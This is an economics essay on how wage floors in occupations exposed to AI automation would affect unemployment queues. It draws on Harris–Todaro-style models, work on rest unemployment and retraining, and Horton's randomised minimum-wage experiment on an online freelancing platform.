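When the outside wage adjusts, more elastic demand means more unemployment, because workers who leave the covered sector push down outside pay until waiting for a covered job becomes worthwhile again. When demand is inelastic, the floor draws people into the covered sector, but this raises outside pay, so fewer of them come. This is why the third and fourth propositions can go either way. The size of the covered sector also matters a good deal. If it had only a tenth of the workforce, an elasticity of 2 would leave 18 people unemployed, close to the 16 in the fixed-wage case.

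Rapanos (2005), in *Minimum Wage and Income Distribution in the Harris-Todaro Model*, found a similar pattern in a model with adjustable farm pay. At given product prices, a higher city wage sends workers to the farms only if demand elasticity in the city is above 1. City unemployment may still rise in that case, but it is more likely to fall if it was high at the start, because the chance of getting a job was already poor. In Rapanos's numerical example, economies of scale raise the elasticity from below 1 to 1.07, enough to reverse the direction in which workers move. A software-based industry may have such economies because its fixed costs are high and additional output is cheap.

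### If capital can move too

The models discussed so far hold each sector's capital fixed. In 1975, W. M. Corden and Ronald Findlay let capital move between sectors and found that a higher city wage could increase city employment. Khan (1980) reports in *Dynamic Stability, Wage Subsidies and the Generalized Harris-Todaro Model* that their sufficient condition for this was that each sector uses labour and capital in fixed proportions and the city sector uses more capital per worker.

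In an invented example, an economy has 200 workers and 300 units of capital, and world markets set the prices of its products. A farm worker needs one unit of capital and a factory worker needs four. With a city wage of 2 and a farm wage of 1, there are 50 factory workers, 50 unemployed and 100 farm workers. The government then raises the city wage to 2.20. Factories can now pay less for capital, so its return falls from 0.50 to 0.45, which lets farms raise their wage to 1.05. City pay has still risen relative to farm pay, so people leave the farms. The capital they used moves to the factories and equips more workers there. Factory jobs rise from 50 to 52.5 and unemployment rises from 50 to 57.5, while farm employment falls from 100 to 90.

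The economist Peter Neary had argued that people would almost never observe paradoxes like this, because they occur only where the economy is unstable. Khan showed that this argument does not rule out Corden and Findlay's case, although this result depends on assumptions about how workers, capital and employers adjust.

The result is unlikely to carry over to AI-exposed work, for a different reason. It holds only if employers can replace few workers with equipment, and Corden and Findlay allowed for only limited substitution. An employer that buys AI software because of a wage floor may need fewer staff for the same output. New investment would then reduce the number of covered jobs.

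Even where capital does not replace workers, economists disagree about whether more of it shortens the queue. Chaudhuri (2005), in *Foreign Capital, Welfare and Urban Unemployment in the Presence of Agricultural Dualism*, notes that foreign investment in a protected economy raises unemployment in models like Corden and Findlay's, another case of the Todaro paradox. Zhao, in *Scale Economies, Unemployment, and Industry Agglomeration*, gets the opposite result by adding economies of scale and letting product prices adjust. In Zhao's simulation, increasing the capital stock by a third lowers urban unemployment from 19 to about 11 per cent.

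Zhao also models trade between a region with a fixed manufacturing wage and a region without one. As trade becomes cheaper, firms and capital leave the region with the fixed wage, and its urban employment rate falls from 91.3 to 90.3 per cent. The drop is small, but work done on a screen costs almost nothing to send abroad, so firms and capital could leave more readily under a wage floor for programmers than under one for factory workers.

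### When AI shrinks the covered occupation

AI can reduce the number of workers employers want at a given wage. It can also make the remaining workers easier to replace, which raises the elasticity of labor demand. In the example above, with outside pay fixed, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 increases the jobs lost to the floor from 11 to 36, but the number of unemployed per lost job falls from about two to less than one half. Most of the additional displaced workers leave for outside work because there are too few covered jobs to justify waiting.

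This reasoning is most reliable for a floor that covers one small occupation. If AI and the floor together pushed people out of many occupations at once, outside pay would probably fall, and the queue could lengthen, as it does in the table with an adjusting outside wage. Outside pay could also fall when the floor covers few people. If most former translators apply for the same editing and teaching jobs, for example, they could lower the pay in those jobs considerably.

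Employers often shrink an occupation by not replacing people who leave, and a hiring freeze removes the vacancies that make waiting worthwhile. A negative growth rate extends Mincer's formula for a growing sector to this case. He did not do this himself, so the figures below for a shrinking occupation are an inference from his algebra. They use the earlier monthly example, with a pay gap of 25 per cent and 3 per cent of staff leaving each month.

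| Covered employment | Vacancies per month, per 100 jobs | Queue per 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 1 per cent a month | 4 | 29 |
| Stays constant | 3 | 22 |
| Shrinks by 1 per cent a month | 2 | 14 |
| Shrinks by 3 per cent a month, with no hiring | 0 | 0 |

A separate calculation supports the extension, because its figures match the formula. Given the pay gap, the discount rate and how long a covered job lasts, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of getting a job is at least 12.2 per cent a month. With three vacancies, 24.5 people can have that chance, and 21.5 of them are still unemployed at the end of the month. With two vacancies, 16.4 people can have it, and 14.4 are still unemployed. With no vacancies, nobody waits because nobody has a chance of getting a job.

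The formula breaks down if the occupation shrinks faster than people quit, because it then gives a negative queue. In practice employers would stop hiring and dismiss staff, and the queue would be zero, as in a freeze. Dismissals also make covered jobs less secure and so less attractive. If each month employers replaced the three people who quit but abolished one other filled job, the queue would be 17. That is shorter than the 22 in a stable occupation, but longer than the 14 when employers shrink the occupation by leaving posts empty, because there are still three vacancies a month.

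In this model, a floor adds little to unemployment while a hiring freeze lasts. Many former staff may still be unemployed, but they would be unemployed without the floor too. The model assumes that they know how few vacancies there are, expect this to continue and can leave for outside work at once. A worker who expects hiring to resume next year, or who needs time to retrain, may stay unemployed much longer.

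The floor can also change the turnover rate. Mincer (1981), in *The Economics of Wage Floors*, reports that workers quit less at first when a floor raises wages, which would reduce vacancies and shorten the queue. Turnover is likely to rise later, because employers provide less training under a minimum wage. He also found that employers raise their hiring standards when jobs are scarce, and some discriminate or favour relatives, so hiring is not purely random.

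Fields warned against estimating the simple two-sector model and treating the result as a forecast. He wanted a richer model in which people keep their jobs from one period to the next, differ in skill, and can search while employed. The calculations above include only the first of these features.

### Employers with power over pay

A common objection to this argument is that employers may not cut jobs when a floor raises pay. Many employers have some power to set wages, which economists call monopsony power even where there are several employers. If such a firm pays slightly less than its rivals, only some of its staff leave. To hire more people, it has to offer higher pay and usually raise the pay of its existing staff too.

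Suppose each worker produces $40 an hour for a firm. The firm can attract 50 workers at $30, and it must raise everyone's pay by 20 cents to attract each additional worker. The fifty-first worker would cost $30.20, plus 20 cents for each of the other 50, or $40.20 in total. That is more than the worker produces, so the firm stops at 50. If the law then sets a floor of $35, the firm has to pay everyone $35 anyway, so an additional worker costs $35. The firm can now attract 75 workers and has a reason to hire them all. The floor has raised both pay and employment, and everyone who wants a job at this firm gets one.

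The outcome differs if the firm has only enough work for 50 people. The floor still eliminates no jobs, but 75 people now want them. This corresponds to zero elasticity in the two-sector model, which produces a longer queue than either elasticity in the first worked example. With a floor of 1.25 and an outside wage of 1, all 100 covered jobs remain, 125 people seek them and 25 are unemployed. Employer power can therefore keep a floor from destroying jobs without shortening the queue. The queue shortens only if employers also want to hire the people whom the higher pay attracts.

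Employers' room to raise pay depends on how far they hold it below the value of what workers produce. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), which combines earlier meta-analyses, concludes that firms could pay about 12 per cent less than that value. This estimate corrects for journals' tendency to publish striking results and is lower than uncorrected estimates. If firms use this power fully, a floor could raise pay by almost 14 per cent before the average worker cost more than they produced. That would be enough for PERI's 13 per cent, but not for a floor of 1.25.

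The average may not apply to white-collar workers. Bachmann, Demir and Frings, in *Labor Market Polarization, Job Tasks, and Monopsony Power*, found that employers have more power over people who do mostly nonroutine cognitive tasks than over those who do routine or manual ones. The most likely reasons are job-specific skills and features of the job other than pay that make people reluctant to leave. Seegmiller (2021) estimated employer power from public firms' stock returns and found that paying workers less than they produce was worth two-fifths of aggregate capital income. He is more cautious about which workers are underpaid, writing that power over skilled workers "may play an important role".

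These workers overlap with those most exposed to AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) compares several measures of exposure, and two of the more recent are highest for business and finance, computing, and education. In Britain, *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) places higher managerial, professional and technical workers at the 69th percentile of exposure on average, compared with the 29th for a group that includes skilled trades and sales. The objection is therefore stronger for managers and analysts than for clerks. Clerical jobs are also fairly exposed, but much of the work is routine, and employers seem to have less power over pay in routine work.

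Employers with power over pay can keep jobs under a wage floor only while each worker produces more than the floor, and AI can remove that margin. In the occupation that pays $40 an hour and has a floor of $38, each worker produces about $45 an hour if employers pay 12 per cent less than workers produce. If AI lowers the value of the work so that pay would fall to $32 without the floor, each worker produces only about $36, and an employer that has to pay $38 will cut jobs. If pay would fall only to $34, each worker would still produce almost $39 and the jobs could survive. Where AI makes the remaining staff more productive, the margin widens and the same floor may cause no job losses.

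## Displaced workers who can wait, retrain or move: what theory predicts

In the Harris–Todaro model, a farm worker who has to pay for the journey to the city is less likely to join the queue for jobs there. Displaced workers are already in a queue and have to retrain or relocate to leave it, so the time, money and skill they would lose by doing so make them more likely to stay. For example, a former claims adjuster is less likely to leave the queue if she has to pay for two years of nursing school.

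### An occupation that loses 30 per cent of its jobs

Suppose 100 people work in an occupation that pays 1 a period, and demand elasticity is 2. Other work pays the same, but the burden of switching makes it worth only 0.8 to them. AI then cuts the number of workers employers want at the old wage from 100 to 70.

Without a floor, pay falls to about 0.84, where employers want all 100 workers again. That is more than the 0.8 workers could get elsewhere, so everyone stays and nobody is unemployed. With a floor at 1, employers keep only 70 workers. People stay in the occupation as long as their chance of a covered job is at least 0.8, which limits the pool to 87.5 people. So 12.5 people leave and 17.5 queue for a covered job.

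With the floor, the 70 people in covered jobs are better off by 0.16 each. The group as a whole is worse off, with a total of 80 compared with about 84 if pay had fallen.

The table repeats the calculation for other moving costs.

| Value of other work after moving costs | Pay without a floor | In the occupation without a floor | Covered jobs with a floor at 1 | Leave, with the floor | Unemployed, with the floor |
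|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 100 | 70 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 86 | 70 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 70 | 70 | 30 | 0 |

If moving costs halve, so that other work is worth 0.9, the queue falls to about 8 people. If moving is free, 30 people leave with or without a floor, and nobody queues. The queue disappears only because the floor is no higher than pay elsewhere. With a floor of 1.10, about 6 people would still be unemployed.

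Demand elasticity matters a lot when a floor raises pay, but it does not affect the size of the queue when the floor holds pay at its old level. In that case it affects only the outcome without a floor. With an elasticity of 0.5 and other work worth 0.8, pay without a floor would fall to 0.8 and about 22 people would leave the occupation. The floor would eliminate only eight jobs but result in 17.5 people unemployed, because nine people who would otherwise have left would stay and wait.

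The example assumes that pay would fall freely if the law allowed it. If employers would have kept pay at 1 anyway and dismissed 30 people, the floor would have no effect, because the same queue would form without it. The example also treats moving costs as a permanent loss of 0.2 a period. Ignoring interest, that adds up to two years' pay for someone with ten years left to work, far more than the price of a short course. The figure would be more reasonable for someone whose new job makes no use of twenty years' experience.

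The example gives everyone the same moving cost, but differences in that cost can affect the length of the queue. Suppose half the workers could move for nothing and the other half had other work worth 0.6. The average value of other work would still be 0.8. If 30 people from the first half leave, the remaining 70 all have jobs and there is no queue. If the layoffs fall on the second half instead, they would rather wait than leave even when their chance of a job is as low as 0.6. An employer that asks for volunteers before dismissing anyone could therefore shorten the queue.

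The example otherwise keeps the assumptions of the basic Harris–Todaro lottery, with fixed pay in other work. Workers also know that the fall in demand is permanent.

People choosing a first occupation do not face the moving cost. They would not join the queue, where the expected wage is 0.8, because they can earn 1 elsewhere at once. The queue should therefore shrink as its members retire or give up, though this could take a long time. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar argue in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* that labour markets adjust more slowly when an innovation favours work whose skills differ greatly from those used elsewhere. The adjustment then depends less on older workers changing jobs and more on younger generations entering the new work.

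### Waiting for the old job to come back

Displaced workers may also wait because demand for their old work might recover. In *Search and Rest Unemployment*, Alvarez and Shimer (2008) describe rest unemployment, in which people without work stay loosely attached to their old industry and wait for conditions there to improve. They distinguish this from search unemployment, in which people look for the best job available anywhere. When they fitted their model to American data, many more people appeared to be resting than searching. The model has no wage floor, so some displaced workers would probably wait for their old jobs even without a legal minimum.

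In *Unions and Unemployment*, Alvarez and Shimer (2014) model a union as a minimum wage combined with a rule that the longest-serving members get the available jobs. The economy has many separate labour markets, and productivity in each one rises and falls at random. When productivity falls far enough, the minimum wage stops pay from falling with it, and employers lay off their newest staff. A laid-off worker can return at no cost if productivity recovers. A worker who leaves has to spend time finding another market and starts there at the bottom of the seniority list.

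In this model, a binding wage floor always creates some rest unemployment, and no one who is laid off leaves at once. A worker who has just lost a job is next in line to get it back, and productivity is about as likely to rise as to fall over the next few days. Leaving immediately would give up that chance, and a worker who waits can still leave later. Falls in productivity have no tendency to reverse themselves in the model, so workers wait because a recovery is possible, even though they have no particular reason to expect one.

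The same reasoning explains why some spells of unemployment become very long. Many people return to work within weeks, after a small improvement in their market. For those who do not, the market has probably had repeated bad shocks, and it now needs a large recovery before they return. The chance of getting a job therefore falls the longer someone has been unemployed.

Alvarez and Shimer illustrate this with two wage floors, one about 40 per cent higher than the other. The average spell of unemployment lasts four months with the lower floor and ten months with the higher one. People who have already been unemployed for a long time can expect to wait about four more months with the lower floor and about another year with the higher. Alvarez and Shimer call their choice of parameters cursory and their results preliminary, so the direction of the effect deserves more confidence than the numbers.

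Some older evidence fits this account. Alvarez and Shimer cite a 1990 study by Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer of people who had lost their jobs. Those who expected their old employer to recall them but were not recalled stayed unemployed longer than similar people who had never expected a recall.

Whoever sets the floor may change it as demand changes. In the model, a union that cares equally about all its members sets the floor at a fixed multiple of what being out of work is worth to them. The multiple is smaller when demand for their work is more elastic. When Alvarez and Shimer raise the elasticity from 2 to 3 and hold the floor constant, rest unemployment barely changes, at about 16 per cent of the workers in the market. If the union can reset the floor, it lowers it by 25 per cent, and rest unemployment drops to 3 per cent. Demand in the model becomes more elastic because customers can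 switch to other products, not because software can replace the workers. Even so, the result suggests that a floor written into a statute could cause more unemployment than one that a bargaining council reviews every year, if the council is willing to lower it.

### Who gets the remaining jobs

The rationing rule, which determines who gets the scarce covered jobs, has a large effect on the length of the queue. When employers choose by lot, Alvarez and Shimer obtain Harris and Todaro's unemployment rate, 1 − *w*/*W*, where *w* is now the value of other work and *W* is the floor. In the moving-cost example this is 20 per cent, or 17.5 out of the 87.5 people who stay. When employers choose by seniority, and workers can move freely between markets, the formula becomes:

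Unemployment rate by seniority = 1 − (*w*/*W*)^(1/*η*)

The number *η* is greater than 1 except in an extreme case, so the rate is lower. This number rises with workers' impatience and with the rate at which they leave for unrelated reasons. The values in Alvarez and Shimer's numerical example imply an *η* of about 2.3, which would reduce the 20 per cent to about 9.

Allocating jobs by seniority instead of by lottery shortens the queue. Under a lottery, everyone who stays has the same 80 per cent chance of a job. Under seniority, the longest-serving staff are almost certain of work, while the newest are out of work now and have only the prospect of a job later. Because the newest workers' chances are worse than the 80 per cent average, more of them leave.

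The formula also suggests how an AI shock might differ from an ordinary slump. In the numerical example, demand for workers drifts down by about 3 per cent a year, with random ups and downs around that trend. If it drifted down by 10 per cent a year instead, the 9 per cent would fall to about 5 per cent. Greater uncertainty would raise the figure, because it makes a large recovery more likely and workers can still quit later. Workers should therefore wait less during a steady decline that everyone can see than during a period when nobody knows how far AI will go.

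There could be no queue if employers ration jobs by skill. If they keep the 70 most capable people, and everyone knows their rank, the other 30 have no reason to wait. Uncertainty about rank brings back some of the queue. Suppose 60 people are sure of a job, 20 are sure they will not get one, and the 20 in the middle compete for the last 10 jobs. Of those 20, 12.5 stay, of whom 2.5 are unemployed. AI may make rank harder to judge if it changes which skills employers value.

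| How employers fill the 70 covered jobs | Unemployed | Leave the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| By lot, with every job open each period | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| By lot, with only vacancies open | 15 | 15 |
| By seniority | 7 | 23 |
| By skill, with some ranks uncertain | 2.5 | 27.5 |
| By skill, with all ranks known | 0 | 30 |

The vacancies-only row uses Mincer's many-period formula with the same monthly turnover and discount rates as before. The seniority row is the roughest because it applies a formula for a fluctuating market to a single fall in demand.

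A rule that shortens the queue does so by leading more displaced workers to leave it, so it is not necessarily better for them. When jobs are rationed by skill, those who leave are the workers employers want least. The example gives them other work worth 0.8, but other employers may also want them least. They could instead try to meet the higher hiring standards. Mincer lists longer schooling among the consequences of wage floors, and a displaced worker who spends a year gaining a credential for the old occupation is, in effect, still waiting for a job in it.

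Most AI-exposed occupations probably don't use strict seniority rules. Alvarez and Shimer report a survey from the early 1980s by Katharine Abraham and James Medoff, who asked workers who had witnessed layoffs whether a senior employee ever lost a job before a junior one. Among unionised hourly workers, 84 per cent said this never happened, compared with 24 per cent of non-union salaried workers. The survey is old, but much of the work most exposed to AI is salaried and non-union. If a floor came with sectoral bargaining, unions might also obtain seniority rules, which by this reasoning would offset part of the floor's effect on unemployment.

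### When retraining cannot keep up

Many displaced workers need new skills before they can take other work. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, February 2026) models what happens when workers lose their jobs faster than the retraining system can absorb them. In the model, AI eventually takes over a fixed share of jobs, 35 per cent in the main simulation, and only the speed of the takeover varies.

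Displaced workers enter a pool of people who are retraining and looking for work. Each year, some finish retraining and start non-routine jobs, which AI cannot do. Others give up and leave the labour force permanently. People are more likely to give up when non-routine jobs pay little or when the pool is crowded, which the model measures as the number of newly displaced workers relative to the number completing retraining.

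| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Year in which displacement peaks | 20 | 3 |
| Displaced at the peak, share of the workforce per year | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| Labour force participation in the long run | 93.2% | 85.3% |
| Pay in non-routine work in the long run, compared with the start | −20% | −15% |

The same number of people lose their jobs whether AI adoption is fast or slow, but about 8 per cent more of the workforce permanently stops looking for work when it is fast. Long-run pay is higher after fast adoption only because fewer retrained workers compete for the jobs. Since people who have stopped looking no longer count as unemployed, comparing long-run unemployment rates would miss most of the damage.

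These scenarios exaggerate the likely difference. Levy Yeyati gives a plausible range for the adoption-speed parameter of 0.3 to 0.6, based on surveys of AI use, but sets it to 0.15 for the slow case and 1.0 for the fast one. The model also has no fixed number of training places, though its description suggests limited capacity. Each person completes retraining at a rate of 20 per cent a year, however many others are retraining, and crowding matters only because it makes people more inclined to give up. The measure of crowding even improves as the pool grows, because more people then complete retraining. A model with a real cap on places might well produce larger losses.

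The model assumes that displaced workers never look for their old kind of job, so there is no queue for covered work. It also contains no wage floor, so a floor's effect on the pace of displacement can only be inferred. Firms in the model adopt AI when it produces the same output more cheaply than routine workers do. A floor that holds up routine pay makes AI the cheaper option sooner and in more firms, which would speed up displacement and increase crowding.

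The harm from a floor that sped up AI's spread would depend on the initial speed. In the simulations, the share of the workforce that gives up permanently is 6.8 per cent at a speed of 0.15, 10.7 per cent at 0.36 and 14.7 per cent at 1.0. Raising the speed from 0.15 to 0.36 therefore does about as much damage as raising it from 0.36 to 1.0. If AI is already spreading very fast, a floor that speeds it up slightly would add little harm.

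A queue for covered jobs could even relieve some of the crowding, because if some workers wait a year before retraining, they do not all arrive at once. But those who wait spend that year unemployed and have less time to recover the cost of training.

A floor would do more damage in this model if it also covered the jobs that displaced workers move into. Retrained workers find jobs only because pay in non-routine work falls far enough for employers to hire them. Under slow adoption, that work eventually absorbs retrained workers equal to about 26 per cent of the workforce. If a floor prevented pay there from falling by more than 10 per cent, the same equations imply that it would absorb only about 11 per cent. That figure is probably too low, because Levy Yeyati leaves out the extra demand that AI-driven growth would create, and an extension of the model shows that new kinds of work reduce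 the fall in pay. Even so, the result gives a legislature reason to be careful about adding occupations to a list of covered jobs once displaced workers have begun to move into them.

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Old to Adjust*, assumes that older displaced workers are more likely to give up and less likely to complete retraining, so an ageing workforce has a harder transition even if retraining capacity stays the same. Seniority rules would help here because the first people to lose their jobs would mostly be younger. They would help less if AI eliminated nearly the whole occupation and the layoffs reached senior staff.

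### Taking other work and still applying

The queue also depends on how well people can search for covered jobs while doing other work, a possibility the basic Harris–Todaro model rules out. Fields's 1975 paper, *Rural-Urban Migration, Urban Employment and Underemployment, and Job Search Activity in LDCs*, starts from the idea that the forces behind the choice between country and city also shape choices between labour markets within a city. That makes it easier to apply to occupations than Harris and Todaro's original model.

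In the model, as Fields (2006) describes it in *Modeling Labor Market Policy in Developing Countries*, workers can look for a good formal job in three ways. They can stay unemployed and search full time, take informal work in the city and search part time, or farm and search part time. The unemployed have the best chance of a formal job but earn nothing, while farmers have the worst chance but earn the most as they search. For a laid-off support agent, the equivalents might be searching full time, temping in a nearby office and starting a new career in another town.

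Suppose other work pays 0.8 and requires no retraining or move, so people can leave it at any time. Covered jobs again pay 1, and there are 70 of them for 100 people. If people in other work have no chance of getting a covered job, 17.5 people are unemployed, as before. If their chance is half that of a full-time searcher, only about six are unemployed. Once it reaches three-quarters, nobody stays unemployed to search. The queue disappears before the two chances are equal because people in other work earn 0.8 while they search.

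Looking for a new job while working in another is easiest when the new job is an office job, because applying often takes only an evening and an internet connection. Unemployed applicants still have some advantages, since they can attend interviews at any hour and start the next day. Employers may see a spell of either unrelated work or unemployment as a sign that someone's skills are out of date.

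Being able to search while working elsewhere helps people less when their moving costs are high. Someone who has spent two years training as an electrician has little reason to return to an insurance office for the same pay. A worker considering such a move therefore has to choose between waiting and leaving, as in the moving-cost example. Temporary work close to the old occupation lets people keep looking, but it is also the work most likely to attract others who have lost the same job.

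If almost everyone can look for covered jobs while working elsewhere, a floor should affect pay more than unemployment. In what Fields calls a crowding model, everyone who cannot get a high-paid job takes a low-paid one, and the more people do so, the less those jobs pay. Easier search also increases competition, because people who already earned 0.8 elsewhere and never worked in the covered occupation could apply for covered jobs without giving anything up. Displaced workers would then get fewer of the remaining jobs, but they would also have less reason to stay unemployed in the hope of getting one.

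The unemployment rate can depend on where the extra applicants come from. In Bandopadhyay's multi-sector model, urban unemployment falls when informal city workers search more effectively but rises when rural workers do. Those two groups cannot easily be matched to particular jobs in a rich country, but the result means that improving search from outside work does not always reduce unemployment in models of this type.

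### Unemployment benefits and the choice to wait

Displaced workers can wait only if they have something to live on. Fields attributes the low unemployment rates of poor countries mainly to the fact that most people there cannot afford to be out of work for long, so they take whatever informal work they can get. A laid-off analyst with severance pay, savings and unemployment insurance can afford to wait.

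In the moving-cost example, a benefit of 0.2 for people without work lengthens the queue from 17.5 to about 23, because staying is now worthwhile with only a 75 per cent chance of a job. At a benefit of one-third of the old wage, all 30 displaced workers stay and queue. A higher benefit would lengthen the queue further only if it attracted people from outside the occupation.

Without the floor, neither benefit would have any effect in this example. Pay would fall to 0.84, well above what the unemployed receive, and everyone would keep working. The additional unemployment comes from combining the two policies. A study of benefits in places without a wage floor could therefore underestimate their effect in places with one, and vice versa.

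Where a union or bargaining council sets the floor, benefits may raise the floor too. In Alvarez and Shimer's model, with a demand elasticity of 2, the union's preferred floor is twice the value of being out of work. If benefits count towards that value, each extra dollar of benefit raises the floor by two dollars. Members who already have secure jobs gain most from the increase.

Time limits on unemployment benefits make waiting less attractive. Under the higher of Alvarez and Shimer's two wage floors, half of all unemployment spells last more than about 25 weeks, so nearly half would outlast the usual American limit of 26 weeks. Senator Wyden's proposal to pay benefits for up to 52 weeks when unemployment is very high would cover many of these longer spells. But the longer benefits would be available when displaced workers had the fewest other jobs to go to, so some of them would have been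 unemployed anyway.

The conditions attached to a payment can matter more than its size. In the example, a government top-up of 0.1 for people who took other work would shorten the queue from 17.5 to about 8. Halving moving costs would have the same effect, as would a grant covering half the cost of retraining. A benefit of 0.1 with no conditions would lengthen the queue from 17.5 to 20.

A longer queue for jobs can sometimes be the better outcome. In Levy Yeyati's model, people leave the labour force when staying seems worth less than leaving. Income during retraining would presumably persuade some of them to stay. They would count as unemployed for longer if they were also looking for work, but more of them would eventually return to a job.

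## A randomised wage floor in online freelance work

The length of the queue depends on how many jobs employers cut under a wage floor and whom they hire for the rest. Both are hard to observe in ordinary labour markets, because legislatures do not set minimum wages at random and few records show how productive each worker is. Horton (2025), in *Price Floors and Employer Preferences*, avoided both problems by running an experiment on an online platform where employers hire freelancers for programming, design, writing, data entry and other remote work.

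### The experiment

When an employer posted an hourly job, the platform's software randomly gave it no floor or a floor of $2, $3 or $4 an hour. Of 159,656 openings, 121,704 had no floor, and each of the three floors applied to between 12,000 and 13,000. Freelancers applied by naming an hourly wage. If someone asked for less than the floor, the platform told them to ask for more but not how much more. It did not tell employers or freelancers about the experiment. The experiment had ended by the time the platform announced a general floor, in 2014 according to a chart in Horton's 2025 appendix.

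These floors would be too low to matter in most American jobs, but in administrative work here, such as data entry and web research, the median wage was near $4 and a quarter of hires earned less than $3. The top floor was therefore about as high, relative to existing pay, as Senator Murphy's $25.

The working-paper version, Horton (2017), reports the effect sizes. "Low-wage openings" are those that a statistical model predicted would pay $5 or less.

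| Change compared with no floor | $2 | $3 | $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings filled, low-wage openings | −2.5% | −5% | −10% |
| Pay of those hired, all openings | almost +10% | almost +10% | +15% |
| Pay of those hired, administrative work | +15% | +25% | almost +40% |
| Hours per filled opening, all openings | −5% | −9% | −5% |
| Hours per filled opening, administrative work | over −15% | −20% | −20% |

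The $4 floor lowered the share of all openings that employers filled by about 2 percentage points, from 35 per cent. Hours fell much more than hiring did. With unfilled openings counted as zero hours, as in the appendix, the floors cut hours by 13 to 19 per cent overall and by 26 to 35 per cent in a narrower group of administrative jobs.

Horton's regressions imply a rough demand elasticity, although he does not estimate one. In low-wage openings, each extra dollar on the floor raised the pay of those hired by about 10 per cent. It cut hours per filled opening by about 7 per cent and the number of filled openings by a little over 2 per cent. Total hours therefore fell by about as much as pay rose, which implies an elasticity of around 1. Measured by filled openings instead of hours, the elasticity is only about a quarter. In the simple lottery with a fixed outside wage, a higher floor lengthens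 the queue if the elasticity is 1 or less. But the experiment took the openings as given, so these figures leave out any jobs that a floor would stop employers from posting.

### Better workers for the same jobs

Part of the fall in hours came from clients switching to faster freelancers. Suppose a client has 1,600 records to enter. One freelancer enters 10 records an hour and asks for $2 an hour, so the job costs $320. Another enters 16 an hour and asks for $3.50, so it costs $350. Without a floor, the client hires the slower freelancer. A $3 floor raises the slower freelancer's price to $480, so the client hires the faster one. The client makes one hire either way, but hours fall from 160 to 100 and the slower freelancer loses the job.

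Horton measured freelancers' productivity by what they had earned before the experiment. Under the $4 floor, employers filling administrative and low-wage openings hired people who had earned about 15 per cent more in the past than those hired without a floor. He estimates that this switch to more productive workers explains about half of the fall in hours. It explains only part of the rise in pay, because employers also paid more for workers of similar productivity.

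The $4 floor raised the share of low-wage hires from the United States from 7 to about 10 per cent and lowered Bangladesh's share from 21 to about 18 per cent. The lower floors had no clear effect on the nationality of hires. Most of the switching was between people who would look alike in a survey, so a conventional study could easily have missed it. Even when a study finds that a minimum wage left the number and make-up of staff unchanged, employers may still have switched workers.

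### A floor for the whole platform

After the experiment, the platform gave about two and a half months' notice and then applied a $3 floor to all hourly jobs. Horton compared the weeks around the change with the same weeks a year earlier. Pay rose by 10 to 15 per cent and hours per filled job fell by about 6 per cent. The new hires had previously earned about 5 per cent more, so employers again shifted towards hiring more productive people.

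If anything, employers filled a larger share of their openings, probably because they posted fewer of the low-paid jobs. The published paper reports a large drop in postings of jobs where the floor would probably have raised pay. In the working paper, administrative work's share of all openings fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. If that work had made up a quarter of openings, as it did in the experiment, its share fell by 20 to 28 percent. Horton warns that such shares drift over time, so this estimate is weaker than the experimental ones. Still, anyone who looked only at the share of openings filled would have concluded that the floor eliminated no jobs.

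Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, reach a similar conclusion from a model fitted to 170,000 job openings on a large platform between 2008 and 2010. When they simulate a 10 per cent tax on hiring, employers post fewer jobs and fill fewer of them, and freelancers as a group lose even if they get the tax revenue back. The tax differs from a wage floor but raises the cost of labour in much the same way, and most of the harm again comes from jobs that employers don't post.

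### The least productive displaced workers

The Harris–Todaro model treats hiring as a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance, but on this platform the floor made employers less likely to hire the workers whose pay it was meant to raise. Freelancers who had been asking for between $2 and $3 had been getting about 1.5 per cent of the jobs they applied for. Their chance fell by about 1 percentage point after the platform-wide floor took effect.

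They would therefore need around 200 applications to win a job instead of 67. Stanton and Thomas assume each application takes five minutes, so workers would spend almost 17 hours applying instead of under six, for a contract that typically lasts about a week. The expected wage per application falls by 60 per cent for someone who has to raise their asking wage from $2.50 to $3.

Horton found no sign that they left the platform or sent fewer applications than better-paid freelancers did, although a fall that large should have made many of them give up. But he followed them for only two weeks, and they might be slow to react because rejection is so common in this market. A freelancer who sent 20 applications would have received no offer about 74 per cent of the time before the floor and about 90 per cent after it, so a run of rejections would be little evidence that their chances had got worse.

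A displaced transcriber who is slower than most could make the same mistake. If she judges her chances by the average, she may wait months for a job that the floor has made her unlikely to get. A floor could therefore lengthen unemployment for the least productive displaced workers even where hiring by skill shortens the queue overall.

Weaker applicants also have some hope of being hired because employers don't compare everyone who applies. Stanton and Thomas estimate that the average employer considered only 18 applicants, usually the earliest. A mediocre freelancer who applied quickly could therefore get a job ahead of a better one who applied too late.

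### From freelancers to an occupational floor

Freelancers did not know which openings had a wage floor, so the experiment could not have produced a queue for those jobs, and the number of applications per opening did not change. The later floor was public, but Horton has no data on whether people turned down other work to wait for the better-paid jobs. Rejected applications do not measure unemployment either. In Stanton and Thomas's data, about 16,600 people a month applied for 5,600 hourly jobs and 1,100 were hired, but many of the rest may have had other work.

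The worldwide pool of freelancers probably made it easier to replace the least productive workers. Employers could find better workers for slightly more money, and freelancers who already charged more than $3 did not raise their rates after the floor was introduced. If one country set a floor for paralegals, employers would compete for a smaller group of good candidates, whose pay would rise, so switching to them would save less.

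The platform's short contracts also matter. Almost every job is soon open again, so turnover is close to that of the Harris–Todaro lottery, and employers could change whom they hired within weeks. A bank that keeps its staff for years would make the same change slowly, mostly as it filled vacancies. The change would affect displaced workers sooner than existing staff, because displaced workers are the ones applying.

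Horton's floors applied only to hourly jobs. He found no sign that employers switched to paying a fixed price per project, but a permanent law would give them more reason to. On the platform studied in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), employers posted 2.7 times as many fixed-price jobs as hourly ones between 2021 and 2024. According to an answer in a forum thread started by Luke H (2023), Upwork, one of the largest platforms, has a minimum of $3 an hour for hourly contracts but generally only $5 for a whole fixed-price project. A legal floor for design or translation would need a way to convert a project price into an hourly wage.

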